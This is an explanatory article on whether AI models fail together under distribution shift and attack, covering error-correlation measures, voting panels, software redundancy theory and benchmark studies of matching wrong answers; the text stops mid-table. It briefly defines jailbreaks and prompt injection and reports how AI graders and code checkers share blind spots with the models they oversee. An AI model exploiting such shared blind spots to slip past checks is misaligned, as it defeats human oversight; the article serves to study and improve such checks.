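# Do AI Models Fail Together in Unfamiliar Situations and Under Attack?

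## What it means for models to fail together

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from many examples. A chatbot learns from text, and an image classifier learns from labelled photographs. All such models make mistakes, and a common way to limit the harm is to use more than one model on the same case. Two models might read the same scan, one might review code that another wrote, or several might answer the same question, with the majority deciding.

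The extra model helps only when it is right and the original is wrong. If both miss the tumour, the check passes, and people trust the wrong result more than they would have without it. So the value of a check depends on whether the two models make mistakes on the same cases, as well as on how many mistakes each makes.

Most measurements of how often models fail together come from ordinary test questions, but people rely on checks most in unusual situations, such as a new disease, a market crash or an attacker trying to get past a filter. Whether models make mistakes on the same cases more often in those situations depends a good deal on what one measures, because "failing together" can refer to several different quantities.

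### Two models, four counts

Run two models, A and B, on 100 cases with known answers and sort the results. With invented numbers:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 78 | 7 |
| **A wrong** | 5 | 10 |

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten ways of scoring the overlap between classifiers, and several of them use only the four counts in a table like this one. Joint failure, meaning two or more models being wrong on the same case, is the bottom right corner: 10 cases in 100. Disagreement is the 7 plus the 5. Error correlation, which describes how far one model's being wrong goes with the other's being wrong, uses all four counts:

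r = (78 × 10 − 7 × 5) / √(85 × 15 × 83 × 17) ≈ 0.56

The numbers under the square root are each model's totals of right and wrong answers. The result is 0 when A's mistakes are unrelated to B's, and 1 when the two models are always wrong on the same cases. Here A is wrong on 15% of cases and B on 17%, so if their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only two or three cases in 100.

When both models err at the same rate p, the relation between the measures is simple:

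joint failure = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two models each fail with probability p and their errors have correlation r, they fail together with probability p² + rp(1 − p). The p² term is the rate expected from coincidence alone, and the second term is what correlation adds. Joint failure can therefore grow because r grows or because p grows, and treating the two as the same causes a lot of confusion. When the models have different error rates, r cannot reach 1. If one model errs on 5% of cases and the other on 40%, r cannot exceed about 0.28, even if the weaker model repeats every mistake of the stronger one.

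### Three or more models

For a larger group the natural number is the all-models-wrong rate, the share of cases on which every model is wrong. One might hope to calculate it from the pairwise correlations. That is impossible once the group has three members, as Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves with a small example. Take four equally common cases and two possible patterns of error:

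| Case | Pattern 1: who is wrong | Pattern 2: who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | C |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | A |

In both patterns, each model is wrong half the time and every pair of models has an error correlation of zero. But all the models are wrong at once 25% of the time in pattern 2 and never in pattern 1.

Any scheme that passes on one of the models' own answers, whether by a vote or by sending each question to the model most likely to get it right, must fail when all of them are wrong. The rate at which this happens therefore limits how accurate such a scheme can be. When Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, all 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice what a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. But a low rate does not guarantee that a vote will work. In pattern 1, the majority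 is wrong on three cases out of four, even though at least one model is right on every case.

When questions have more than two possible answers, we can also measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer. If they choose different wrong answers, someone may notice the disagreement. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer to questions both got wrong in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, the rate was 60%, compared with the one third expected if models picked at random among the wrong options. They preferred this measure to plain agreement because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right.

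Matching errors can make a majority vote of models less accurate than the best single model. In the benchmark from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions. A majority vote of the 15 still scored only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

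### What averaging can and cannot remove

For models that produce numbers instead of choices, the diversity prediction theorem gives an exact equation, which Scott Page of the University of Michigan popularised as "Crowd Error = Average Error − Diversity". Crowd error is the squared distance between the average prediction and the truth. Average error is the mean of the individual squared errors. Diversity is the spread of the predictions, measured as their mean squared distance from their own average.

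Suppose three models predict that a hospital will admit 40, 55 and 70 patients tomorrow, and it admits 50. Their squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The mean prediction is 55, and the three predictions' squared distances from it are 225, 0 and 225, which average 150. The squared error of the mean prediction is the difference between these averages, 175 − 150 = 25, which matches its miss of 5 patients.

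If the predictions are instead 65, 70 and 75 with the same truth, the average squared error is about 417, the spread is about 17, and the crowd's squared error is 400. Averaging removes almost none of the error because all three predictions miss on the same side.

The theorem needs no assumption about independence. Each model's error is its distance from the group's average plus the group's distance from the truth. When these errors are squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish because distances from an average sum to zero. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends this kind of identity to many other ways of scoring error, including some for classification. The theorem also works for probabilities on yes/no questions, with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used the theorem to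 explain a result from 113 forecasting questions. Grok 4 was third in accuracy among their five models, yet dropping it hurt the best team's accuracy more than dropping any other member did, because its forecasts resembled the others' least. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were close to interchangeable.

More disagreement does not necessarily make a crowd's average prediction more accurate. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows that the average error and the spread come from the same predictions, so changing one generally changes the other. In Romaniega's example, the spread of two predictions rises from 0.04 to 0.14, while the crowd's squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.1056, because the average moves away from the truth as the predictions move apart. This matters in unusual conditions, where one would expect models both to disagree more and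 to make larger errors.

### How many votes a panel is worth

For panels that vote, there is a handy conversion from correlation into a number of independent voters. If n models have an average error correlation of r, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging n independent votes divides their variance by n, but averaging cannot cancel the variation that correlated votes share. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance as the average of the correlated votes.

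Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine language models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could raise this to at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent.

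The formula uses only the average pairwise correlation, so by Chen's argument it cannot determine the all-models-wrong rate. It also leaves out how often the models are wrong, which determines the result of the worked example below.

### Novel conditions and adversarial pressure

Conditions are novel for a model when the cases it encounters differ from the data it learned from. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and it can arise without anyone intending it. It can be mild, as with X-rays from a hospital whose machines were not in the training data, or drastic, as with a disease first described after the training data ended.

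In an attack, someone intends the model to fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was made for.

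Failures under attack need a different measure. An attacker typically keeps trying inputs until model A fails, so A is wrong on every input the attacker keeps, and the correlation formula above becomes zero divided by zero. We can instead measure transfer, the share of those inputs on which model B also fails. The fair comparison is B's error rate on the same inputs before the attacker altered them.

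Case difficulty is how likely a typical model is to get a case wrong, and it can be high even for entirely familiar material. Most models may get a competition mathematics problem wrong even though it looks much like thousands of problems in their training text. A redesigned road sign, on the other hand, may be trivial for any driver but unlike anything in a model's data. Much of the evidence about language models comes from hard exam questions, so it is only indirect evidence about novelty.

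### A worked example

Suppose two equally accurate models each err on 5% of routine cases, with an error correlation of 0.5, and on 40% of novel cases, with a correlation of 0.3. These numbers are invented but plausible. The formula for joint failure gives 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.6% for the routine cases and 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 23.2% for the novel ones.

| | Routine cases | Novel cases |
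|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | 5% | 40% |
| Error correlation | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Both right | 92.6% | 43.2% |
| One right, one wrong | 4.8% | 33.6% |
| Both wrong | 2.6% | 23.2% |

From routine to novel cases, the correlation fell but joint failure rose about ninefold. The models were more independent in one sense, since nine of them would be worth 2.6 effective votes on novel cases, compared with 1.8 on routine ones. But they would still miss far more novel cases together, so the correlation alone is misleading.

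Disagreement rose sevenfold, and a jump like that can alert a person that something is wrong. It doesn't help with the cases on which the models agree. If the questions are yes or no, two wrong models necessarily give the same answer, and agreement between the models is then mistaken about once in 36 times on routine cases and more than once in three on novel ones. The main change is that there are eight times as many mistakes to catch on novel cases. B is only slightly worse at catching them. When A is wrong, B is right 47.5% of the time on routine cases and 42% on novel ones.

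### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Models fail together in unfamiliar situations" can mean any of these:

1. Each model errs more often.
2. More cases are missed by every model at once.
3. Errors are more correlated than case difficulty explains.

In the example, the first two hold, but nothing supports the third. Higher error rates alone can produce much of a rise in joint failure. Even if the correlation on novel cases had been zero, the two models would have been wrong together on 16% of them, six times the rate on routine cases. So a rise in joint failure is no evidence that the models' errors have become more alike.

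Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A hospital that wants to know how many wrong diagnoses will get past two models, one checking the other, needs only the joint failure rate, whatever its cause. Someone deciding whether to replace the checker with a model from another company needs to know the excess correlation, which is the correlation between the models' errors that remains after accounting for case difficulty. If the two models miss the same cases only because those cases are hard for any model, a different checker of the same quality won't help much.

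Excess correlation is also the hardest of these to measure, because it depends on what counts as difficult. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed. Shuffling each model's errors among items with similar human disagreement reduced the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty in this sense explained little of it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found nearly the opposite when it estimated each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

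The two results are less contradictory than they look, because how hard a question is for people is only loosely related to how hard it is for models. *RIDE* (2025) had 35 models answer 2,000 mathematics questions and found a rank correlation of only 0.34 between the models' error rate and the human difficulty rating. Both measures of difficulty are also biased. Human ratings miss whatever is hard for machines in particular. Ratings based on the models' own answers can hide shared flaws, because if every model learned the same falsehood in training, the question is rated as hard and the shared flaw isn't counted.

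Even a perfect measure of question difficulty would leave some ambiguity about why models fail together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) looked at rough numerical estimates by small models and found that the errors of different models had correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 across four data sets. It lists similar training text, the construction of the questions, and mistakes in the answer key among the possible causes. A mistake in the answer key makes every model that answers correctly count as wrong.

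## Why failures might bunch in unusual conditions, and why they might not

The oldest explanation of why separate systems fail together comes from software engineering. Engineers had long used redundant hardware, since a spare pump is unlikely to wear out at the same moment as the main one. N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Several teams write a program from one specification without talking to each other, a computer runs all the programs, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers hoped that programs written separately would fail independently.

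### Some cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this hope fails even if the teams never influence each other. They considered all the programmers who might write the program and let θ(x) be the share whose program fails on input x. This share is case difficulty, but for programs instead of models.

If two programs are picked at random, their failures on any particular input are independent, because someone who knows θ(x) learns nothing more about one program from seeing the other fail. But on an input drawn at random, one failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing a pair of coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin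 lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

The general result follows from a standard identity, the law of total covariance. Let A equal 1 when model A is wrong and 0 when it is right, define B the same way, and let X be the case. Then

Cov(A, B) = E[Cov(A, B | X)] + Cov(E[A | X], E[B | X])

E stands for an average and the bar for "given". The first term on the right is how far the two errors go together once we know what kind of case it is. The second is how far the two models' chances of error rise and fall together from case to case. Eckhardt and Lee's assumptions make the first term zero and give both models the same chance of error θ(X), so the second term is just the variance of θ. Therefore

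P(both wrong) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

A variance is never negative, so the two models fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every case is equally hard. If all cases were very hard but equally hard, the models would fail often, but still independently.

In an invented example, 90% of cases are routine and 10% are unusual. Two models each have a 2% error rate on routine cases and a 50% error rate on unusual ones, and their errors are independent within each condition. Each model is then wrong on 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8% of cases. Both are wrong on 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.46% if their errors were independent overall. The error correlation is 0.33. The unusual cases contain about 74% of each model's errors and nearly 99% of the joint failures.

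The correlation also depends on how many unusual cases there are, even though nothing about the two models changes:

| Share of cases that are unusual | Each model's error rate | Both wrong | Both wrong if unrelated | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 0.29% | 0.06% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 0.46% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 26% | 12.5% | 6.8% | 0.30 |
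| 100% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

Majority voting helps a panel of models less when their failures bunch on the same inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. Because difficulty varies across inputs in their example, it takes seventeen programs to do that well.

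A larger panel is sometimes worse, because adding models makes a wrong majority more likely on yes/no cases that most models get wrong. In the example above, models get unusual cases wrong exactly half the time, so a majority vote does too, and the panel's error rate never falls below 5% however many models join. If the error rate on unusual cases were 60%, a single model would be wrong on 7.8% of all cases, a panel of three on 6.6%, a panel of fifteen on 7.9%, and a very large panel on 10%.

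### Models that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that everyone finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption and let teams use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or testing routines. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

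P(both wrong) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B and vice versa, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example, suppose the unusual cases come in two equally common kinds. Model A errs on 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, and model B does the reverse. Each still errs on half the unusual cases, but they fail together on 9% of them instead of 25%. The error correlation is −0.64 among unusual cases but still 0.07 over all cases, because both models do worse on unusual cases than on routine ones. If each model got every case of its harder kind wrong and every case of the other kind right, the overall correlation would drop to about −0.07.

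It is hard to know in advance whether real methods complement each other like this. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, say better-than-independent failure may be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity", because they saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They still expect different methods to help somewhat, since no two methods have exactly the same weak points. But if the second method is much less reliable than the first, the mixed pair can fail together more often than two programs written by the first method. Mixing methods can also make a majority vote of three worse, at least in constructed cases.

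AI models may be more likely to fail together than separately written programs, because they share much of their training data. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the covariance formula to a model that writes code and another that looks for flaws in it. Ghanem argues that if the two share training data, the second tends to regard as normal the same flaws that the first tends to write. Static analysers and formal proofs work differently, so they can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover.

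Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws that someone planted independently. A checker that misses 30% of the builder's flaws and 10% of the planted ones has a ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a ratio below 1 means that the checker and builder complement each other. Ghanem treats the idea that models used to build, defend and attack software all fail together as an untested hypothesis.

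Shared training can raise either term in the law of total covariance. It can make the same cases hard for both models, which raises the second term, or make their errors tend to occur together even among equally hard cases, which raises the first term, the excess correlation. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) estimated how much each contributes when copies of one language model observe the same teammate in the card game Hanabi. With Claude models, all three copies were wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as independence would predict. A statistical model using only each teammate's difficulty and the language model's accuracy predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times, so difficulty accounted for most of the bunching.

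Data alone cannot show how much of the correlation between AI models' errors comes from shared difficulty and how much is excess. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* proves that any pattern of joint errors fits some statistical model in which errors are independent once the right hidden conditions are fixed. For example, each combination of right and wrong answers can be treated as its own condition, in which each AI model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. All the correlation then counts as difficulty. Researchers therefore have to decide how much to let difficulty vary, and whether to let it differ between AI models, before they can measure excess correlation.

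### Common shocks

Suppose that a fraction p of cases are ones that every model gets wrong, because of one event or bad input that reaches all of them. On the remaining cases, each of m models errs independently at rate a. Then

all-models-wrong rate = p + (1 − p) × a^m

Adding models shrinks a^m towards zero but does not change p, so the rate never falls below p. This is the common-shock model, and Chen uses it to explain why correlations between pairs of models can make a large group look safer than it is.

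To see how large the error can be, let p be 1% and a be 10%. Each model is then wrong on 10.9% of cases, and the error correlation between any two models is only 0.08. The table compares this group with another that has the same error rate and pairwise correlation but no shocks. In the second group, difficulty varies smoothly from case to case, following a beta distribution.

| Number of models | All wrong, common shocks | All wrong, smoothly varying difficulty | All wrong, independent errors |
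|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99% | 1.99% | 1.19% |
| 3 | 1.10% | 0.49% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 0.0009% | practically 0 |

With two models, the two groups are indistinguishable. With ten, all the models in the group exposed to shocks are wrong at once about 1,100 times as often as in the other group. Chen proves a similar result for the bell-curve model that researchers usually fit to such data. That model matches the true rate of joint failure for pairs but underestimates it by a growing factor as the group gets larger.

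Mathematically, a common shock is a case whose difficulty is 100%, meaning that every model misses it. The distinction matters to a buyer because the remedies differ. If 95% of models miss a case, a large enough group of independent models will probably include one that gets it right, although a majority vote will still go wrong. If every model reads the same failed sensor, no model can help, and the remedy is a second sensor. A false statement repeated throughout the training text can have the same effect, as can a specification that leaves out something essential. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write many versions of one program and traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

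In unusual conditions, p might be larger. For example, a storm can take down a weather station just when people most need a forecast, and every model that uses the station loses its data at once. But the formula does not require this, because a shock can also be ordinary, like a typing error in a shared database.

### Why models might disagree more about strange cases

Shared difficulty and common shocks both make failures bunch, but research on underspecification gives a reason to expect the opposite. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on data like the training data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a model's starting values, then determine which model training produces.

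They varied these choices and then stress-tested the resulting models, for example on images from a different source or patients from a particular subgroup. The models covered computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In every area, models that performed about equally well on ordinary tests behaved differently on some of the stress tests.

If two models are each wrong on at most 1% of familiar yes/no questions, they can disagree on at most 2% of them, because one of the two must be wrong whenever they disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) points out that their behaviour on familiar data therefore looks nearly identical. Ordinary tests, which use familiar data, cannot show which model will do better elsewhere. The 2% limit does not apply to unfamiliar cases, where the models might disagree about everything.

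Suppose every ship in the training photographs is on water and every lorry is on a road. A model can then tell them apart perfectly by either shape or background. On new photographs of ships being carried along roads on trailers, a model that uses background would call every ship a lorry, while a model that uses shape would get them all right. Two models that use background would both be wrong on every one of these photographs, but a model that uses background and one that uses shape would never be wrong on the same photograph.

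If a fraction s of training runs produces models that classify by background, then s is what Eckhardt and Lee call the difficulty of these photographs, and two models picked at random are both wrong with probability s². But any particular pair is wrong together on all of the photographs or on none. Littlewood and colleagues similarly warn that, for software, the theory describes averages over all the programs people might have written, and a particular pair can be much better or worse than average.

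Whether failures bunch therefore depends largely on s, which will be close to 1 if using the shortcut improves a model's score on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have reflected things the doctors knew that the rest of the image didn't show. In that case, a model that ignored them would have scored worse on similar data, and any model trained to score as well as possible on the same photographs would learn the same shortcut, whichever company built it.

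Researchers don't yet know how often ordinary training makes models diverge and how often it gives them the same shortcuts. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trained sets of models that performed about equally well on familiar data but differently elsewhere, and concluded that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some degree. However, its method looks for models that differ, so the results show that such models exist but are weaker evidence of how often two companies would end up with them by accident.

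*WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets with real-world shifts such as new hospitals or regions, offers some evidence that models fail together. Accuracy varied between training runs only slightly more on shifted data than on familiar data. The average standard deviation was 2.6 percentage points compared with 2.0, excluding two data sets where the shifted test covered a small subgroup and was naturally noisier. One explanation the paper offers is that its training data came from several sources, which may rule out some shortcuts. The result is weaker evidence of shared failure than it looks, because two models can be equally accurate and still miss different cases.

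### What each account predicts

The accounts differ in what they predict about error correlation, and in what should happen when someone adds or replaces a model.

| Account | Error correlation in unusual conditions | Effect of more or different models |
|---|---|---|
| Shared difficulty | High if unusual cases vary in difficulty, near zero among equally hard ones | Another model of the same quality misses the same proportion of hard cases; the all-models-wrong rate keeps falling as models join |
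| Common shocks | Rises as shocks cause more of the errors | All-models-wrong rate stops falling at p; only a separate source of information helps |
| Divergence | Falls, possibly below zero | Extra models help, because some of them are likely to be right |
| Shared shortcuts | Rises, even among cases that people find equally easy | Extra models help only if they learned from different data |

All four are compatible with more joint failures in unusual conditions, so telling them apart requires comparing cases of similar difficulty, or swapping one model for another to see whether the overlap shrinks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that the failures of AI-written programs overlapped more on extreme inputs. The overlap was much greater between programs written by the same model than between programs by different models, and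 this gap widened on the extreme inputs. Difficulty that was the same for every model would not produce such a gap.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same two models. They might give different answers about the ships on trailers, rely on the same shortcut about ink marks, and both fail when the camera breaks. "Unusual" covers many different situations, and there is no reason to expect the correlation between failures to change in the same direction in all of them.

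### A measuring trap from finance

Economists have had a similar argument about stock markets, which often seem to move together more in a crisis. If the link between markets really strengthens under stress, investors lose the protection of holding shares in several countries when they most need it. Economists call a stronger link of this kind contagion, and for years they tested for it by comparing correlations before and after a crash.

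Forbes and Rigobon (2002), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, showed that this test is biased. Suppose returns in market y equal a constant, plus a fixed multiple of returns in market x, plus noise that is unrelated to x. In a crisis, x swings more widely. The multiple hasn't changed and neither has the noise, but more of the movement in y now comes from x, so the correlation rises. If the correlation is r in calm times and the variance of x grows by a proportion δ, the measured correlation becomes

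r × √((1 + δ) / (1 + δ × r²))

With r = 0.3 and a tenfold increase in variance (δ = 9), the measured correlation is about 0.7, even though the link between the markets has not changed in strength.

In the 1999 working paper that preceded the article, Forbes and Rigobon applied this correction to the Hong Kong crash of October 1997. It reduced the number of markets whose correlation with Hong Kong rose significantly from 15 of 27 to one, Italy. Hong Kong's correlation with the Netherlands was 0.35 over the full period. In the month after the crash, it was 0.74 uncorrected and 0.40 corrected.

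The correction relies on assumptions, in particular that y does not influence x and that no unobserved event moves both markets. In a 2005 reply, *Some Contagion, some Interdependence*, Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia found evidence of contagion from Hong Kong in at least five of 17 countries, where earlier tests had found it in only one. So the bias is real, but its size is open to dispute.

The lesson carries over only in part to models whose answers are either right or wrong. The error rate a fixes each answer's variance at a × (1 − a). Forbes and Rigobon's formula does not apply, because it assumes noise of constant size.

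There is still a similar bias. Suppose two models each have a hidden score for every case and get the case wrong when their score is below some threshold. Their scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. If the threshold gives each model a 5% error rate, the correlation between their errors is 0.20. If harder conditions raise the error rate to 50%, that correlation rises to 0.33, although the correlation between the scores is the same. Above a 50% error rate, the correlation between errors falls again, so the bias can go in either direction.

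Statisticians call the correlation between the hidden scores the tetrachoric correlation, and confusing it with the ordinary error correlation can badly distort results. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis of 67 models. On the mathematics problems, the ordinary correlation was 0.53 and the tetrachoric correlation was 0.78. Using the ordinary correlation made the rate at which all the models were wrong look 32 times as high as the bell-curve model predicted, when the correct figure was about 2.5 times.

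The choice of test cases can also mislead researchers. In the example of routine and unusual cases, the correlation between the two models' errors was 0 among routine cases, 0 among unusual cases and 0.33 in a mixture with 10% unusual cases. A researcher who compared routine cases with the mixture would conclude that stress makes the models' errors more correlated, while one who compared the mixture with unusual cases alone would conclude that it makes them less correlated.

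Forbes and Rigobon's correction can apply directly to models that predict quantities, such as prices or hospital admissions. But it assumes that no hidden event affects both models' predictions, and that assumption is least safe during a crisis.

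## Language models on easy and hard questions

Researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Public leaderboards often keep every model's answer to every question, so anyone can check whether hundreds of models made the same mistakes and compare the results on easy and hard questions. Hard questions are usually the closest that exam-style tests come to unusual conditions, though a hard question is not necessarily an unusual one.

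### The same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues used data from two leaderboards. The 60% rate of matching wrong answers comes from Stanford's HELM, which had answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. The other leaderboard belongs to Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, and covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models both answered one of these questions wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Wrong answers matched more often than chance for every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

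They then used regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to the matching rate when the other features stay fixed. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture about 8. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 points, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often. Some models from different companies matched almost perfectly. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

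Better models may make the same errors more often because of the kind of questions they still miss. A very accurate model misses few questions, and many of those are likely to have a misleading option or a mistake in the answer key. Other accurate models will tend to miss them in the same way.

A second group reached the same result about accuracy with a different measure. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a score that doesn't rise merely because both models are good. An older measure, error consistency, already corrects for accuracy:

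score = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

But it counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident each model was. Goel and colleagues changed both parts of the formula. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its stated probabilities. Chance agreement becomes the probability that both are right, plus the probability that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option by chance.

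Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so they would agree on 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity score is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would. By this measure, leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

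This matters when one model grades another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But Llama scored higher, 51% to 41%, on a multiple-choice version graded with an answer key. The bias remained after adjusting for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias on HELM, where judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

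### What counts as chance

Both measures assume that a model with no knowledge picks evenly among the wrong options, but models have habits that break this assumption. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options of 48 graduate-level science questions and found that two OpenAI models avoided option D whatever it contained, choosing it about 15% of the time instead of 25%. Two models with the same habit will match more often than they would if they guessed evenly.

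Ding allowed for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves its preference for certain letters but breaks any link to particular questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same option on 10 of them (67%), compared with 31% expected after shuffling. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched on 10 of 14 (71%), compared with 38%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched on 6 of 12 (50%), compared with 27%, which could be luck. So letter preferences don't explain all the agreement between models from different companies, though the samples are tiny. All four models missed the same six of their 46 shared questions, but the answer key may be wrong on some of those. For one of them, the key lists B and all four models answered D.

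In a much larger study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) also accounted for tempting wrong options. They gave ten benchmarks to 38 models. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question match, and counted only the matches beyond that rate. Pairs still gave matching wrong answers more often than this rate predicted, but the excess was smaller for models that write differently. The study measured similarity in writing by how much space a compression program saves when it compresses two models' answers to open-ended prompts together, adjusting for how often each character appears. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average excess was 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the answers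 made almost no difference, with an average excess of 0.14 for both the closest and the most distant pairs.

On all ten benchmarks, models that wrote more differently from each other tended to fail together less often. The link was strongest on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, which are among the hardest of the ten. The choice of a second model may therefore matter most on hard questions, but this is a modest association among 38 models, and nobody has shown that choosing models that write differently makes a panel safer.

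### What this does to panels

Kohli's nine judges, which were worth about 2.2 independent votes, came from seven companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each company left seven judges worth 1.9 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering also lowered the figure to 1.9. Kohli estimates that groups of human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of item.

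All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

The vote of all nine judges barely beat the best single judge on the main data set, and it lost on two others, by 77.7% to 84.2% and by 88.7% to 91.2%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote of 15 models also fell short of the best one. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, and the rate at which its failing models chose the same wrong option supports that. But the models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, so weak models outvoting strong ones could also explain it. The vote still beat the models' average of about 74.5% by nearly ten points, so a user who cannot tell in advance which model is best would gain from voting.

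Chen found that a majority vote among three models did worse on average than the best of the three, across all 455 trios drawn from 15 models of mixed quality. With six models of similar accuracy, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model.

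### Easy questions against hard ones

None of this settles whether errors become more correlated as questions get harder. The finding that better models share more errors comes from comparing models of different ability, rather than questions of different difficulty.

Chen's work contains a direct comparison. The same 15 models answered an easier mix of four benchmarks, covering school arithmetic, general knowledge, school science and competition mathematics, and a harder one, MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question:

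| | Easier mix | Harder set |
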